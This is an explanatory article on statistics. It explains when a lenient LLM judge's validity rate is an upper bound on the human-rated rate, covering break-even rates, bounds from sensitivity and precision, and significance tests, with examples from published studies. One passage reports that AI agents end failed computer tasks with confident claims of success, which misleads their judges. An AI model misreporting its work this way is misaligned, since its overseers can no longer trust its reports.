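# Reading LLM-Judged Validity Rates When the Judge Accepts More Than Human Raters

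## What a validity rate measures and what makes a judge permissive

A validity rate is the share of items that meet a stated standard. The items might be answers to questions, exam exercises, mathematical proofs or recordings of a computer task. In much current AI research, a language model (a program that generates text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) produces them in bulk. Human rating is slow and costs money, so researchers often give the standard to another language model, called the judge, which marks each item valid or invalid. The share of items the judge accepts, before any correction, is the judged rate.

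The judged rate is often the number that a paper reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe it as common practice to sum up an evaluation by the fraction of responses that the judge marks correct. Human raters come in at the start, if at all. According to Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, experts typically rate a convenience sample, researchers compare those ratings with the judge's, and if agreement clears some threshold they rely on the judge alone from then on and discard the human ratings. Many papers skip even that. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that 46% of those from 2025 used a judge, while 16% checked one against human evaluation. (Language models did the reading for that survey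 too. On whether a paper had made such a check, they matched human annotators 88.9% of the time.)

Comparing a judge with human raters sometimes shows that the judge is more lenient. *SciToT* (2026) is a benchmark of generated queries that imitate those of someone who only partly remembers a scientific paper. People evaluated 100 of the queries, and the judge was slightly more lenient than they were. It marked only two queries in the full dataset as non-relevant. Readers have to take the judge's leniency into account when interpreting this very high validity rate.

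The definition of a valid item varies considerably between studies. In question answering, an item is valid if the answer is correct. The standard is less obvious for a generated exam question, because a fluent question can still have two defensible answers, have none, or test something other than what the teacher intended. Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2025), in *Generate-Then-Validate*, therefore had seven experts answer 64 generated multiple-choice questions and decide whether each one tested its stated learning objective, then had a language model do the same.

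Validity can also mean that an AI agent did what an instruction asked on a computer. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 records of agents operating websites, phones and desktop machines. Three annotators read each record in full, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The annotators accepted 440 runs under a strict rule that counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the environment.

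### Two raters and 200 items

In a hypothetical example, people and a judge each rate the same 200 items. The people accept 120 and reject 80. The judge accepts 114 of the items the people accepted and 32 of the items they rejected.

| | Humans accept | Humans reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 114 | 32 | 146 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The human reference is the set of human verdicts, which may come from one rater or from an agreed combination of several. The choice matters because people disagree. A calibration sample is a set of items that both the judge and the humans have rated and that researchers use to estimate the judge's errors. All the other quantities can be calculated from the four inner cells.

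| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rated rate | Share of items that the human reference accepts, or would accept if it rated them all | 120/200 = 0.60 |
| Judged rate | Share of items that the judge accepts | 146/200 = 0.73 |
| Sensitivity | Share of human-accepted items that the judge also accepts | 114/120 = 0.95 |
| False-accept rate | Share of human-rejected items that the judge accepts | 32/80 = 0.40 |
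| Specificity | One minus the false-accept rate | 48/80 = 0.60 |
| Precision | Share of judge-accepted items that humans also accept | 114/146 = 0.78 |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity minus the false-accept rate | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |

(That specificity and the human-rated rate both come to 0.60 is a coincidence.)

Sensitivity is the share of human-approved items that the judge accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of human-rejected items that it accepts. Precision is the share of judge-accepted items that humans approve. Precision is easy to confuse with the other two, partly because many studies collect data for only one side of this distinction. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), a panel of judges screened generated exercises for school students and rejected about 36% of them. Eight teachers then rated 446 exercises that had passed the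 screen. They called 86.5% "Good" and marked the others as confusing, factually wrong, irrelevant or open to several valid answers. The 86.5% is the panel's precision. It can't be used to estimate the panel's sensitivity, because the teachers saw none of the rejected exercises, an unknown share of which may have been good.

Youden's J, an index from medical testing, measures whether the judge's verdicts track the human ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge. A judge that accepted 73% of items at random would have a sensitivity of 0.73, a false-accept rate of 0.73 and a J of 0, yet its judged rate would match the one in the table. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything and so reports a rate of 1 whatever the quality of the items. Readers therefore cannot tell from the judged rate alone whether the judge was any good.

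### What "more permissive" does and does not mean

A judge is permissive, or lenient, when it accepts more of the same items than human raters do. Here the judge accepts 146 items and the humans accept 120, a difference of 26 items, or 13 percentage points.

This compares totals, so a judge that accepts more items than humans do can still reject some that humans accept. The judge in the example accepts 32 items that humans reject and rejects 6 that humans accept, so it accepts 26 more in total. On a different set of items, the two kinds of error may offset each other in a different proportion, and the judged rate could even come out too low.

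Real permissive judges have this mixture too. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared four judges with a consensus of three physicians on 50 medical answers. All four judges accepted more answers than the physicians did, but each also rejected between one and four answers that the physicians had accepted.

The literature has no settled measure of leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines it as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, which in the example is 32 out of 38, or 84%. If that share is above one half, the judge is also permissive in the sense used here. The share does not measure the size of the excess, though. A judge that made only two errors in 200, both false acceptances, would score 100%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) subtracts the correct total from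 the judge's total, which is closer to a difference between two rates. When a paper calls a judge "lenient", it helps to check which measure the paper uses.

### Why agreement scores leave out the direction

Most validation reports give an agreement score without the four cells or the two totals. The score is usually the percentage of items on which judge and human reach the same verdict. In the example, that is (114 + 48)/200, or 81%.

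Percentage agreement has a well-known weakness, which is that two raters who both accept most items will often agree by luck. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater accepts. With acceptance rates of 0.73 and 0.60, chance agreement is 0.73 × 0.60 + 0.27 × 0.40 = 0.546, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.546)/(1 − 0.546), about 0.58. The correction can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that 85% agreement there corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

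Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether a judge accepts too much or too little, because both formulas treat the two raters symmetrically. If the two raters in the example are swapped, so that the humans accept 146 items, the judge accepts 120, and both accept 114, agreement is still 81% and kappa is still 0.58, but the judge is now 13 points too strict.

In published results, two judges can agree with human raters about equally often and still give very different success rates. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4-5 matched the human verdicts of Sun and colleagues on 83.3% and 84.5% of the computer-task records, so a researcher going by agreement alone might pick either. But the Gemini model accepted 95.5% of the successful runs and rejected 74.0% of the failed ones, while the Claude model accepted 80.9% and rejected 87.2%. With 440 successes among 1,019 runs, the Gemini model's success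 rate would be about 56% and the Claude model's about 42%, compared with 43% for the human raters. The Claude model's rate is within about a point of the human rate, even though it misjudges more than 150 runs, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel.

A judge can also agree closely with human raters and still be too strict. Suppose the judge and the humans agree on 88% of answers, only the humans accept another 11%, and only the judge accepts the remaining 1%. The judged rate is then ten points below the human rate. A reader who assumed from experience that language models are lenient would adjust the judged rate down when it should go up.

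Agreement is even less informative when nearly all items are valid. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, where one sentence is meant to be acceptable and the other is not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 5.5% of the pairs at most half of them chose the intended sentence. A panel of three language models objected to only 1.7% of the pairs. Its preferences matched the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, compared with 86.9% for a single human judge. The panel's agreement was high because it accepted nearly every pair and nearly every pair was valid. It caught only 11% of the pairs whose label people did not support, while the single human caught 47%. The panel therefore had a false-accept rate of about 0.89 and a J of about 0.1, close to that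 of a judge that accepts at random.

### Three readings of "upper bound"

A researcher whose judge proved permissive on the human-rated sample may still want to report the judged rate as an upper bound on the real rate. "Upper bound" can refer to claims of quite different strength.

The most modest claim is that the same raters, working under the same instructions, would accept no larger a share of the items than the judge did. This was observed for the 200 items in the example, where the raters accepted 0.60 and the judge accepted 0.73, but it is a prediction for another 10,000 items that only the judge has rated.

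Treating a permissive judge's validity rate as a ceiling on the share of items that really are valid also requires the human labels to be right. Suppose that all 120 human acceptances in the example were correct but 40 of the 80 rejections were mistakes, perhaps because the raters missed an unusual but sound argument. The true share would then be 160 out of 200, or 0.80, and the judge's 0.73 would be too low. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the ground truth, which is a reasonable convention as long as the reader remembers it. It is harder to defend where people can reasonably disagree about the standard. Tang and Qu note that a pair may be valid even if people reject its label, since raters' choices can reflect dialect or the way the task was set. Under the strict rule in *OSReward*, the share of runs that end in a correct answer could well exceed the share that annotators pass.

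Finally, a ceiling of 0.73 does not allow for sampling error. If the 200 items are a random draw from a larger pool, the judge's rate over the whole pool could easily be a few points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 0.78. The judge's 13-point excess over the human raters is also uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. So even if the judge's rate is a ceiling on the raters' rate for the whole pool, 0.73 is only an estimate of that ceiling. If the human-rated items are a convenience sample of the kind Kim describes, they may also differ from the rest of the pool, and these margins do not cover that difference.

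A judge accepted more items than human raters did on a small sample, and then judged many items that no person has rated. The first question to settle is whether its validity rate on those items is an upper bound on the rate the same raters would have given, because the other upper bounds build on this one.

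## When the judged rate is an upper bound and when it is not

On items that both the judge and the humans have rated, the gap between the two rates depends only on the disagreements. An item that both accept adds the same amount to each rate, and an item that both reject adds nothing to either. That leaves the false acceptances (items the judge accepts and humans reject) and the false rejections (the reverse):

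$$\text{judged rate} - \text{human-rated rate} = \frac{\text{false acceptances} - \text{false rejections}}{\text{number of items}}.$$

The judged rate minus the human-rated rate equals the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, divided by the number of items. In the example this is (32 − 6)/200 = 0.13. So the judged rate is an upper bound on the human-rated rate whenever the judge makes at least as many false acceptances as false rejections.

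This calculation requires the number of false acceptances and the number of false rejections, and nobody has those counts for items that only the judge has rated. A researcher has to predict them from the calibration sample, and the prediction depends on how good the new items are. A judge can falsely accept only items that humans would reject. If nearly all the new items are good, the judge has few chances to make that error and many chances to falsely reject an item.

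### The break-even rate

Let $\theta$ be the human-rated rate, $p$ the judged rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $f$ its false-accept rate. Humans accept a share $\theta$ of the items, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of those. Humans reject the remaining $1-\theta$, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of those. On average, then,

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

With the example's numbers, 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73. Lee and colleagues start from this relation, as does Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Subtracting $\theta$ from both sides gives the gap:

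$$p - \theta = f(1-\theta) - (1-s)\theta.$$

As the items get better, the false acceptances in the first term shrink and the false rejections in the second grow. They cancel at the break-even rate,

$$\theta^* = \frac{f}{f + 1 - s},$$

which in the example is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. The same judge would give systems of different quality the following rates.

| Human-rated rate | Judged rate | Difference |
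|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.51 | +0.31 |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | +0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |
| 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Suppose humans would accept 95% of a system's answers and the judge accepts 92%. A researcher who reports 0.92 as an upper bound is wrong. The judge was 13 points too lenient on the calibration sample and hasn't changed since, but the items it is judging now are better.

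The break-even rate can be well below 0.89. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a judge that has a false-accept rate of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.9, which gives a break-even rate of 0.75. That judge would look lenient on a system with a validity rate of 0.50, accepting 60% of its answers, but would accept only 84% of the answers from a system with a validity rate of 0.90.

So when a judge is lenient on one sample, we can infer the direction of its error only for systems below the break-even rate. The judged rate is an upper bound for every system only if $s = 1$, meaning the judge never rejects what humans accept. Some judges come close. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of whether language models will help people evade unjust or absurd rules, two reviewers checked 200 of the judge's evaluations. The judge found harm more often than they did, but whenever it found none, their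 consensus also found none. On a separate label for engagement, the consensus matched 96% of the judge's negative verdicts.

Two further consequences of the formula make the problem easier to manage. One is that

$$p - \theta^* = J(\theta - \theta^*),$$

where $J$ is Youden's J, so for any judge with a positive J the judged rate falls on the same side of the break-even rate as the human-rated rate does. A researcher who has estimates of $s$ and $f$ can therefore check a new system without any new human labels. A judged rate of 0.73 is below 0.89, so it is a ceiling. A judged rate of 0.92 is above 0.89, so it is a floor. The other consequence is that when the ceiling fails, it fails by at most $1-s$. For the judge in the example that is five points, which may not matter much if the claim is "below about 0.95" but matters a lot if two systems are three points apart.

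Measured rates do cross over in this way. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) studied systems that translate competition mathematics problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. Their automated judge turned each formal statement back into ordinary language and compared it with the original problem, and Lean experts checked the translations by hand. With one attempt per problem, the experts accepted between 48.0% and 88.1% of translations across eight combinations of system and dataset, while the judge accepted between 49.2% and 58.6%. The judge's rate was 2.4 points too high where the experts' rate was lowest. It was too low for the other seven combinations, by 29.5 points where the experts' rate was highest. Validating the judge only on the combination with the lowest expert rate would have made it look slightly lenient overall.

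But a judge doesn't always reach its break-even rate when quality is high. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), human experts gave university-level proofs an average score of 0.795 out of 1. Most of the seven judges gave a higher average, up to 0.901 for Llama 4 Maverick, and GPT-5.2 Pro came closest at 0.830. These are averages of partial credit, not shares of accepted items, but they suggest that many current judges remain lenient even when quality is fairly high.

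### When the judge's error rates move

The break-even rate is stable only if $s$ and $f$ are. Ospanov and colleagues also ran their systems with 128 attempts per problem, and the automated judge passed 97.5% of one system's translations while the experts passed 62.7%. The experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same translations. The judge had been too strict with one attempt per problem but was about 35 percentage points too lenient with 128, and no single pair of error rates fits both results.

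Changing the model behind the judge can have a similar effect. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares systems that check an AI agent's work against a list of criteria. One of them, Gandalf, made about as many over-acceptances as over-rejections when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-6.1-Sol instead, it made 92 fewer over-acceptances and 155 more over-rejections in each pass over the data, which left about one over-acceptance for every twelve over-rejections. The experiment could not detect a difference in F1, a common accuracy score that weights the two errors equally. Someone who upgraded the judge and checked only F1 would not have seen that it now mostly over-rejected. The paper recommends reporting both kinds of error alongside F1.

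Whether a judge is more lenient than people can also depend on the language of the items. The panel of models that Tang and Qu tested objected to far fewer English sentence pairs than people did. On a French benchmark, the same panel caught 39% of the pairs whose labels people did not support, and 34% of its objections were to such pairs. This means it objected to about 1.15 times as many pairs as people did (0.39/0.34), so it was probably a little stricter than people in French. A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems under test. Fiedler found that one judge's J on biology questions differed by almost 0.3 between two models' answers.

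### Bounds that need less knowledge

A researcher with a full calibration sample can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve for $\theta$. With less information, the researcher can often still work out which values of $\theta$ are consistent with the judged rate.

Of the facts that help bound the human-rated rate, the agreement score is the weakest. The judged and human-rated rates can't differ by more than the share of items on which the judge and humans disagree. With 81% agreement and a judged rate of 0.73, the human-rated rate is between 0.54 and 0.92. It reaches either end only if every disagreement goes the same way.

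Knowing the sensitivity gives a proper ceiling. The items that both accept make up a share $s\theta$ of the total, and this can't exceed $p$, so

$$\theta \le \frac{p}{s}.$$

In the example, dividing the judged rate by the judge's sensitivity gives a ceiling of 0.73/0.95, or 0.77. This is a little higher than the judged rate, but it holds at every level of quality and for any false-accept rate. For the system with a validity rate of 0.95 and a judged rate of 0.92, the ceiling is 0.97. It is also easy to obtain, because estimating sensitivity requires only items that humans have accepted. However, the sensitivity estimate has its own error. With 6 false rejections among 120 accepted items, the sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 0.90, which would raise the ceiling in the first example to 0.81.

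The judged rate $p$ times the judge's precision is a lower bound on $\theta$, because it is the share of items that both the judge and humans accept. In the example, $\theta$ is at least 0.73 × 0.78 = 0.57. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges that score attacks on language models, corrects an attack's judged success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which significantly lowers the reported success of several methods. The product leaves out any successes that the judge missed, so it is safer to read it as a lower bound than as an estimate.

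Unlike the ceiling, this floor does not carry over from one system to another, because precision depends on how many of the items are good. The example's judge has a precision of 0.78 on the calibration sample, but on a system with a true rate of 0.20, only 37% of its acceptances would be right. Multiplying that system's judged rate of 0.51 by the old precision gives a "floor" of 0.40, twice the true rate. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, makes the same objection to an earlier analysis of COVID-19 tests. That analysis assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct, which keeps the upper bound on prevalence at 40% or more even if every test comes back negative. Stoye prefers to put limits on sensitivity, which do not directly restrict prevalence.

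Limits on both error rates give an interval. Solving the linear relation for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f},$$

and as long as $p$ lies between $f$ and $s$, this falls when either error parameter rises. The extremes are therefore at the corners. Suppose a researcher is willing to say only that $f$ is between 0.3 and 0.5 and $s$ between 0.9 and 1. A judged rate of 0.73 then allows anything from (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46 to (0.73 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.72. The top of that interval is just below the judged rate, so here the upper-bound reading survives. With a judged rate of 0.80 the interval would run from 0.60 to 0.83, and it would not.

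| What the researcher knows, given a judged rate of 0.73 | Possible human-rated rate |
|---|---|
| Agreement is 81% | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity is 0.95 | 0 to 0.77 |
| Precision is 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| False-accept rate is 0.3 to 0.5, sensitivity 0.9 to 1 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| False-accept rate is 0.40, sensitivity 0.95 | 0.60 |

Econometricians call this approach partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions rule out some values without fixing a single one. In *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, Manski and Horowitz (1995) showed that researchers can often bound such a quantity. The agreement row is one example of the kind of assumption they studied, a cap on the share of the data that is wrong. In a working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, Horowitz and Manski argued that when data contain errors,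 it is more natural to estimate these bounds than a single number.

The rows that use sensitivity and the false-accept rate are closer to the method of Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*. She starts from the matrix of misclassification probabilities, which for a yes-or-no verdict contains just $s$, $f$ and their complements, and restricts that matrix using what the researcher believes about the errors. Molinari notes that such restrictions can have strong identifying power. In the table, for example, agreement alone leaves a range 38 points wide, and fairly loose limits on the two error rates cut it to 26.

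Judged rates alone can bound the human-rated rate if the judge has rated several systems and makes equal errors on them (the same $s$ and $f$ for every system). For a judge with a positive J, every judged rate lies between $f$ and $s$, so the lowest judged rate is an upper bound on $f$ and the highest is a lower bound on $s$. If the example's judge gave 0.46 to a weak system and 0.92 to a strong one, a judged rate of 0.73 would mean a human-rated rate of at least (0.73 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46) = 0.50 and at most 0.73/0.92 = 0.79. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) derives bounds of this form. They require no human labels, but they depend on the errors being equal, which nobody can check without human labels.

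*Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient* (2010) finds that when the only available figure is a kappa from two independent measurements of the same items, each with unknown errors, it allows an interval for the true rate but no direct correction. Running the same judge twice would not give two independent measurements, since the second run is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

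Limits on a language-model judge's error rates can also be used in a point estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use a small human-labelled sample to compute 75% credible intervals for the judge's two rates, $s$ and $f$. They then find the most likely values of $\theta$, $s$ and $f$ together, keeping $s$ and $f$ within those intervals. Narrow intervals make the estimate more stable when labels are scarce, but they bias it if the real error rates lie outside them. Widening the intervals avoids that bias but makes them less useful for stabilizing the estimate.

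### Whether a small sample establishes the direction

The sample's 13-point excess could also be luck. The usual check is McNemar's test, which ignores the items on which judge and humans agree. If the two accepted equally often in the long run, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In the example there are 38 disagreements, 32 of them false acceptances. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

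$$2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{38}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{38} \approx 0.00002.$$

Chance is not a plausible explanation here, but most validation samples have fewer disagreements than this. A sample of 50 items from the same pool would contain on average eight false acceptances and one or two false rejections. The probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance is 0.04 for eight against one and 0.11 for eight against two. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, whether the paper could claim a direction for the judge's errors would depend on a single item.

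Leniency is harder to detect in a judge that rarely disagrees with people. Even if every disagreement goes the same way, it takes six of them to bring the p-value below 0.05. *SynChain* (2026) audited 100 records and found four false acceptances and no false rejections, for which the exact test gives p = 0.125. So 100 human labels may not show whether an accurate judge is lenient. This is a mild problem in practice, because the excess in the judged rate is then small too.

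A low p-value in McNemar's test shows only that the judge accepts more than humans do on the pool that supplied the sample, and researchers usually want to know more than that. Whether the judge would also accept more than humans for a better system depends on the break-even rate. That rate depends heavily on the number of false rejections, which is small when the judge is lenient. The example has only six, so the 95% interval for the break-even rate runs from roughly 0.78 to 0.95, even though the judge clearly accepts more than humans do on the sample itself.

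### Upper bounds in published papers

Several recent papers treat their own judged rates as upper bounds. This requires only enough human labels to see which way the judge errs, and it avoids a correction that could add more noise than it removes when the human sample is small. The assumed direction of error is also probably right more often than not. Sun and colleagues found that accepting an unfinished computer task was the most common mistake of every judge they tested, and most of the judges in *QEDBENCH* were too generous.

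The clearest example is *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests. It reports the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe reply, so the judge "accepts" a reply by calling it unsafe. Annotators labelled 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. They labelled 186 unsafe, and the judge labelled 226 unsafe. The judge flagged 43 replies that the annotators considered safe and missed 3 that they considered unsafe. The paper calls this bias "strictly one-sided" and concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds.

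The judge accepted 183 of the 186 attacks that human raters accepted (a sensitivity of 0.98) and 43 of the 314 they rejected (a false-accept rate of 0.14). Because it missed three, its bias isn't strictly one-sided. The break-even rate, at which the judged and human rates would be equal, is about 0.89, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.73 to 0.96. The judged rate is therefore very likely an upper bound for any system on which fewer than about seven attacks in ten succeed. Above that it might not be, but at the measured sensitivity it would fall short of the human rate by at most about two percentage points.

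The judged rate may not be an upper bound for a model that refuses in a single sentence. In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused and then added harmless material on the topic, such as advice on prevention. A model that refused in one sentence would give the judge few chances to make this error, so the false-accept rate could be close to 0, and so could the break-even rate. The judged rate would then be slightly too low, again by no more than the judge's small share of misses. The claim in *SARSteer* therefore depends on the judge's high sensitivity. The 14-to-1 ratio of errors, which the paper emphasises, would not be enough if the judge missed more.

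*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) has thinner evidence. Its judge made five false acceptances and no false rejections on 97 replies, and the paper concludes that the judge over-counts attack success and that every result for its defence is conservative. McNemar's test on those errors gives p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The reported kappa implies that the human raters found a successful attack in roughly 45 of the 97 replies. Although the judge missed none of these, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. At that miss rate, and with a false-accept rate of about 0.1, the judge would under-count attacks that succeed more than about 60% of the time. The paper's conclusion is still more likely to be right than wrong, but 97 labels are too few to establish it. Afrasyab, in the study of medical answers, is more careful and declines to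 call the judged rates universal "upper bounds".

When a judge is stricter than human raters, the judged rate is a lower bound rather than an upper bound. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge accepted 62% of a model's answers to legal questions and human raters accepted 72%, partly because the judge marked down correct answers that were not specific enough. Some papers with strict scorers claim a lower bound, as *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) does for citation accuracy.

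*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use outside tools, publishes all four cells for its automatic scorer, so its data can also test this claim. Of 975 annotation cards covering 750 results, 488 record a pass from both the scorer and a human, 26 from the scorer alone, 230 from the human alone, and 231 from neither. The scorer's sensitivity is 0.68 and its false-accept rate 0.10, which puts the break-even rate at 0.24. At these error rates, the scorer's pass rate is a lower bound for agents with a human-rated rate above 0.24, but not for weaker ones. An agent with a human-rated rate of 0.10 would score about 0.16. All 750 results came from the strongest of the models that the researchers ran on their own machines, so the error rates were not measured on the weaker models, which are the most likely to fall below 0.24.

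### What a ceiling leaves open

Whether an upper bound is cautious depends on what the rate measures and who reports it. For someone proposing a defence, an upper bound on the attack success rate is cautious because it does not understate the risk. For someone proposing an attack, the same number is flattering. A validity rate measures something good, so its upper bound is the most flattering number that the evidence permits a dataset's producer to report. The statement "At most 97% of our items are valid" is often true, but readers tend to remember the 97% and forget the "at most".

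An upper bound does not show how far below it the human-rated rate lies. Suppose a judge accepts 73% of all items and never rejects a valid one, so the judged rate is certain to be an upper bound. If the judge also never accepts an invalid item, the human-rated rate is 73%. If it accepts 73% of invalid items, there could be no valid items at all. Only the false-accept rate distinguishes these cases, and estimating it requires items that humans have rejected.

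When the judged validity rate is an upper bound, the judged failure rate is a lower bound, and the relative gap between the judged and human failure rates can be large. In the example, the judge rejects 27% of the items and the humans reject 40%. In the 128-attempt runs of Ospanov and colleagues, the judge rejected 2.5% of one system's translations, while the experts rejected 37.3%.

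## How permissive current judges are, why, and what making them stricter does

Whether a judged rate is a ceiling depends on the judge's sensitivity and false-accept rate, which several studies have measured on large labelled sets. Most judges in these studies accept more than people do, but there are enough exceptions that a researcher shouldn't assume the direction of the error.

### Where judges are lenient

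The broadest evidence concerns AI agents that operate computers. Sun and colleagues ran 27 judges on their 1,019 recorded runs. Human raters had passed 43% of these runs, and going by the published error rates, 24 of the 27 judges passed more. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, accepted nearly every successful run and 54% of the failed ones, so it would have reported a success rate of 74%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge on this set, would have reported 46%. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one across all the judges and by about two to one among the strongest.

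To find out why judges so often pass unfinished tasks, Sun and colleagues changed what the judges could read. Normally a judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's own text from every step. Removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the screenshots changed only 5–7%, about as many as re-running the same judge with some randomness. They conclude that judges rely on the agent's account of events, and so pass failed runs that end with a confident claim of success. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text, so on balance the text helped the judges.

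(The paper also attributes at least 48% of every judge's errors to unfinished tasks. That can't be right for the strictest judge, whose published accuracies imply about 119 false rejections and only 45 false acceptances.)

Small judges also accept too many answers, though by a smaller margin. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general-reasoning questions. The judges saw the correct answer, and their verdicts were compared with those of a program that checked each response against an answer key, not with human ratings. For the three best judges, limited to a verdict of about one word, 60–65% of errors were false acceptances. These judges were wrong on only about 11% of items, so their judged rates were just two or three points too high.

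*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) compared five judges with native-speaking experts on 302 responses to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. On average, four judges awarded 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points more of the available marks than the experts did, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, awarded 1.1 points less. These averages don't show how many responses each judge would pass, and only one expert graded each response.

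The design also favours leniency. The expert listed the errors found in a response, and the judge decided whether each one was there. On that part of the rubric, a judge could match the expert or be more lenient, but could not be stricter.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied leniency using 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on each program, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14, including its own. Human experts labelled all of the nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models. A comment was valid if it identified a problem, suggested a fix or an improvement, or gave accurate though unnecessary explanation. It was invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that the student hadn't written.

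The experts accepted 86.5% of GPT-4's comments and between 92.8% and 95.4% of each of the other five models' comments. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only 7.6% of the comments were invalid, accepting most of them barely raises a judge's overall acceptance rate. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and 75% of the invalid ones would accept 94% of all comments, compared with the experts' 92%.

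Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad comments, with a specificity of 53.5%, but had the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. Those figures imply a judged rate of about 81%, 11 points too low. The largest error by any single judge was also an underestimate. For feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, the judges' rates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, while the experts' rate was 92.8%. So the judged rate was sometimes lower than the experts' rate, even in a study whose main finding is that judges are too agreeable.

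The next approach combined the judges by simple majority, counting a comment as valid if at least eight of the 14 accepted it. This worked badly at first because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly through formatting mistakes, and a missing verdict counted against the comment. The resulting validity rate was wrong by up to 14.8 points for one of the six labelled models. Repairing the data reduced that error to 4.8 points, but the majority still rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments.

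A minority veto, which marked a comment invalid if at least four judges rejected it, did better, with a sensitivity of 95.5%, a specificity of 30.9% and a largest error of 2.8 points. Jain and colleagues needed the expert labels to find that four was the best threshold. In a separate test on held-out models with the unrepaired data, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points.

The veto's success depends heavily on how good the feedback was. Its false acceptances and false rejections cancel when 94% of comments are valid, its break-even rate. The experts accepted 92%, so the errors nearly cancel here. If the same error rates applied to a model whose comments were only half valid, the veto would give a validity rate of 82%.

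Finally, the authors estimated the judges' errors directly. They assumed that each judge has the same error rates for every model it judges, and applied the linear relation between judged and human-rated rates to every pairing of a judge with a model. With 14 models serving as both judges and judged models, there are 196 judged rates and 42 unknowns: 14 validity rates, 14 sensitivities and 14 false-accept rates. They fitted the unknowns to the judged rates by regression, with a penalty for departing from the expert labels where those exist. The best results came from penalizing errors in specificity (one minus the false-accept rate) ten times as heavily as errors in sensitivity.

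Without expert labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. The judged rates alone can't determine the true rate, because strict judges rating good feedback can produce the same numbers as lenient judges rating worse feedback. With expert labels for one model's comments, the regression did as well as the best voting rule. With labels for five models, it estimated the sixth model's rate to within 1.2 points on average.

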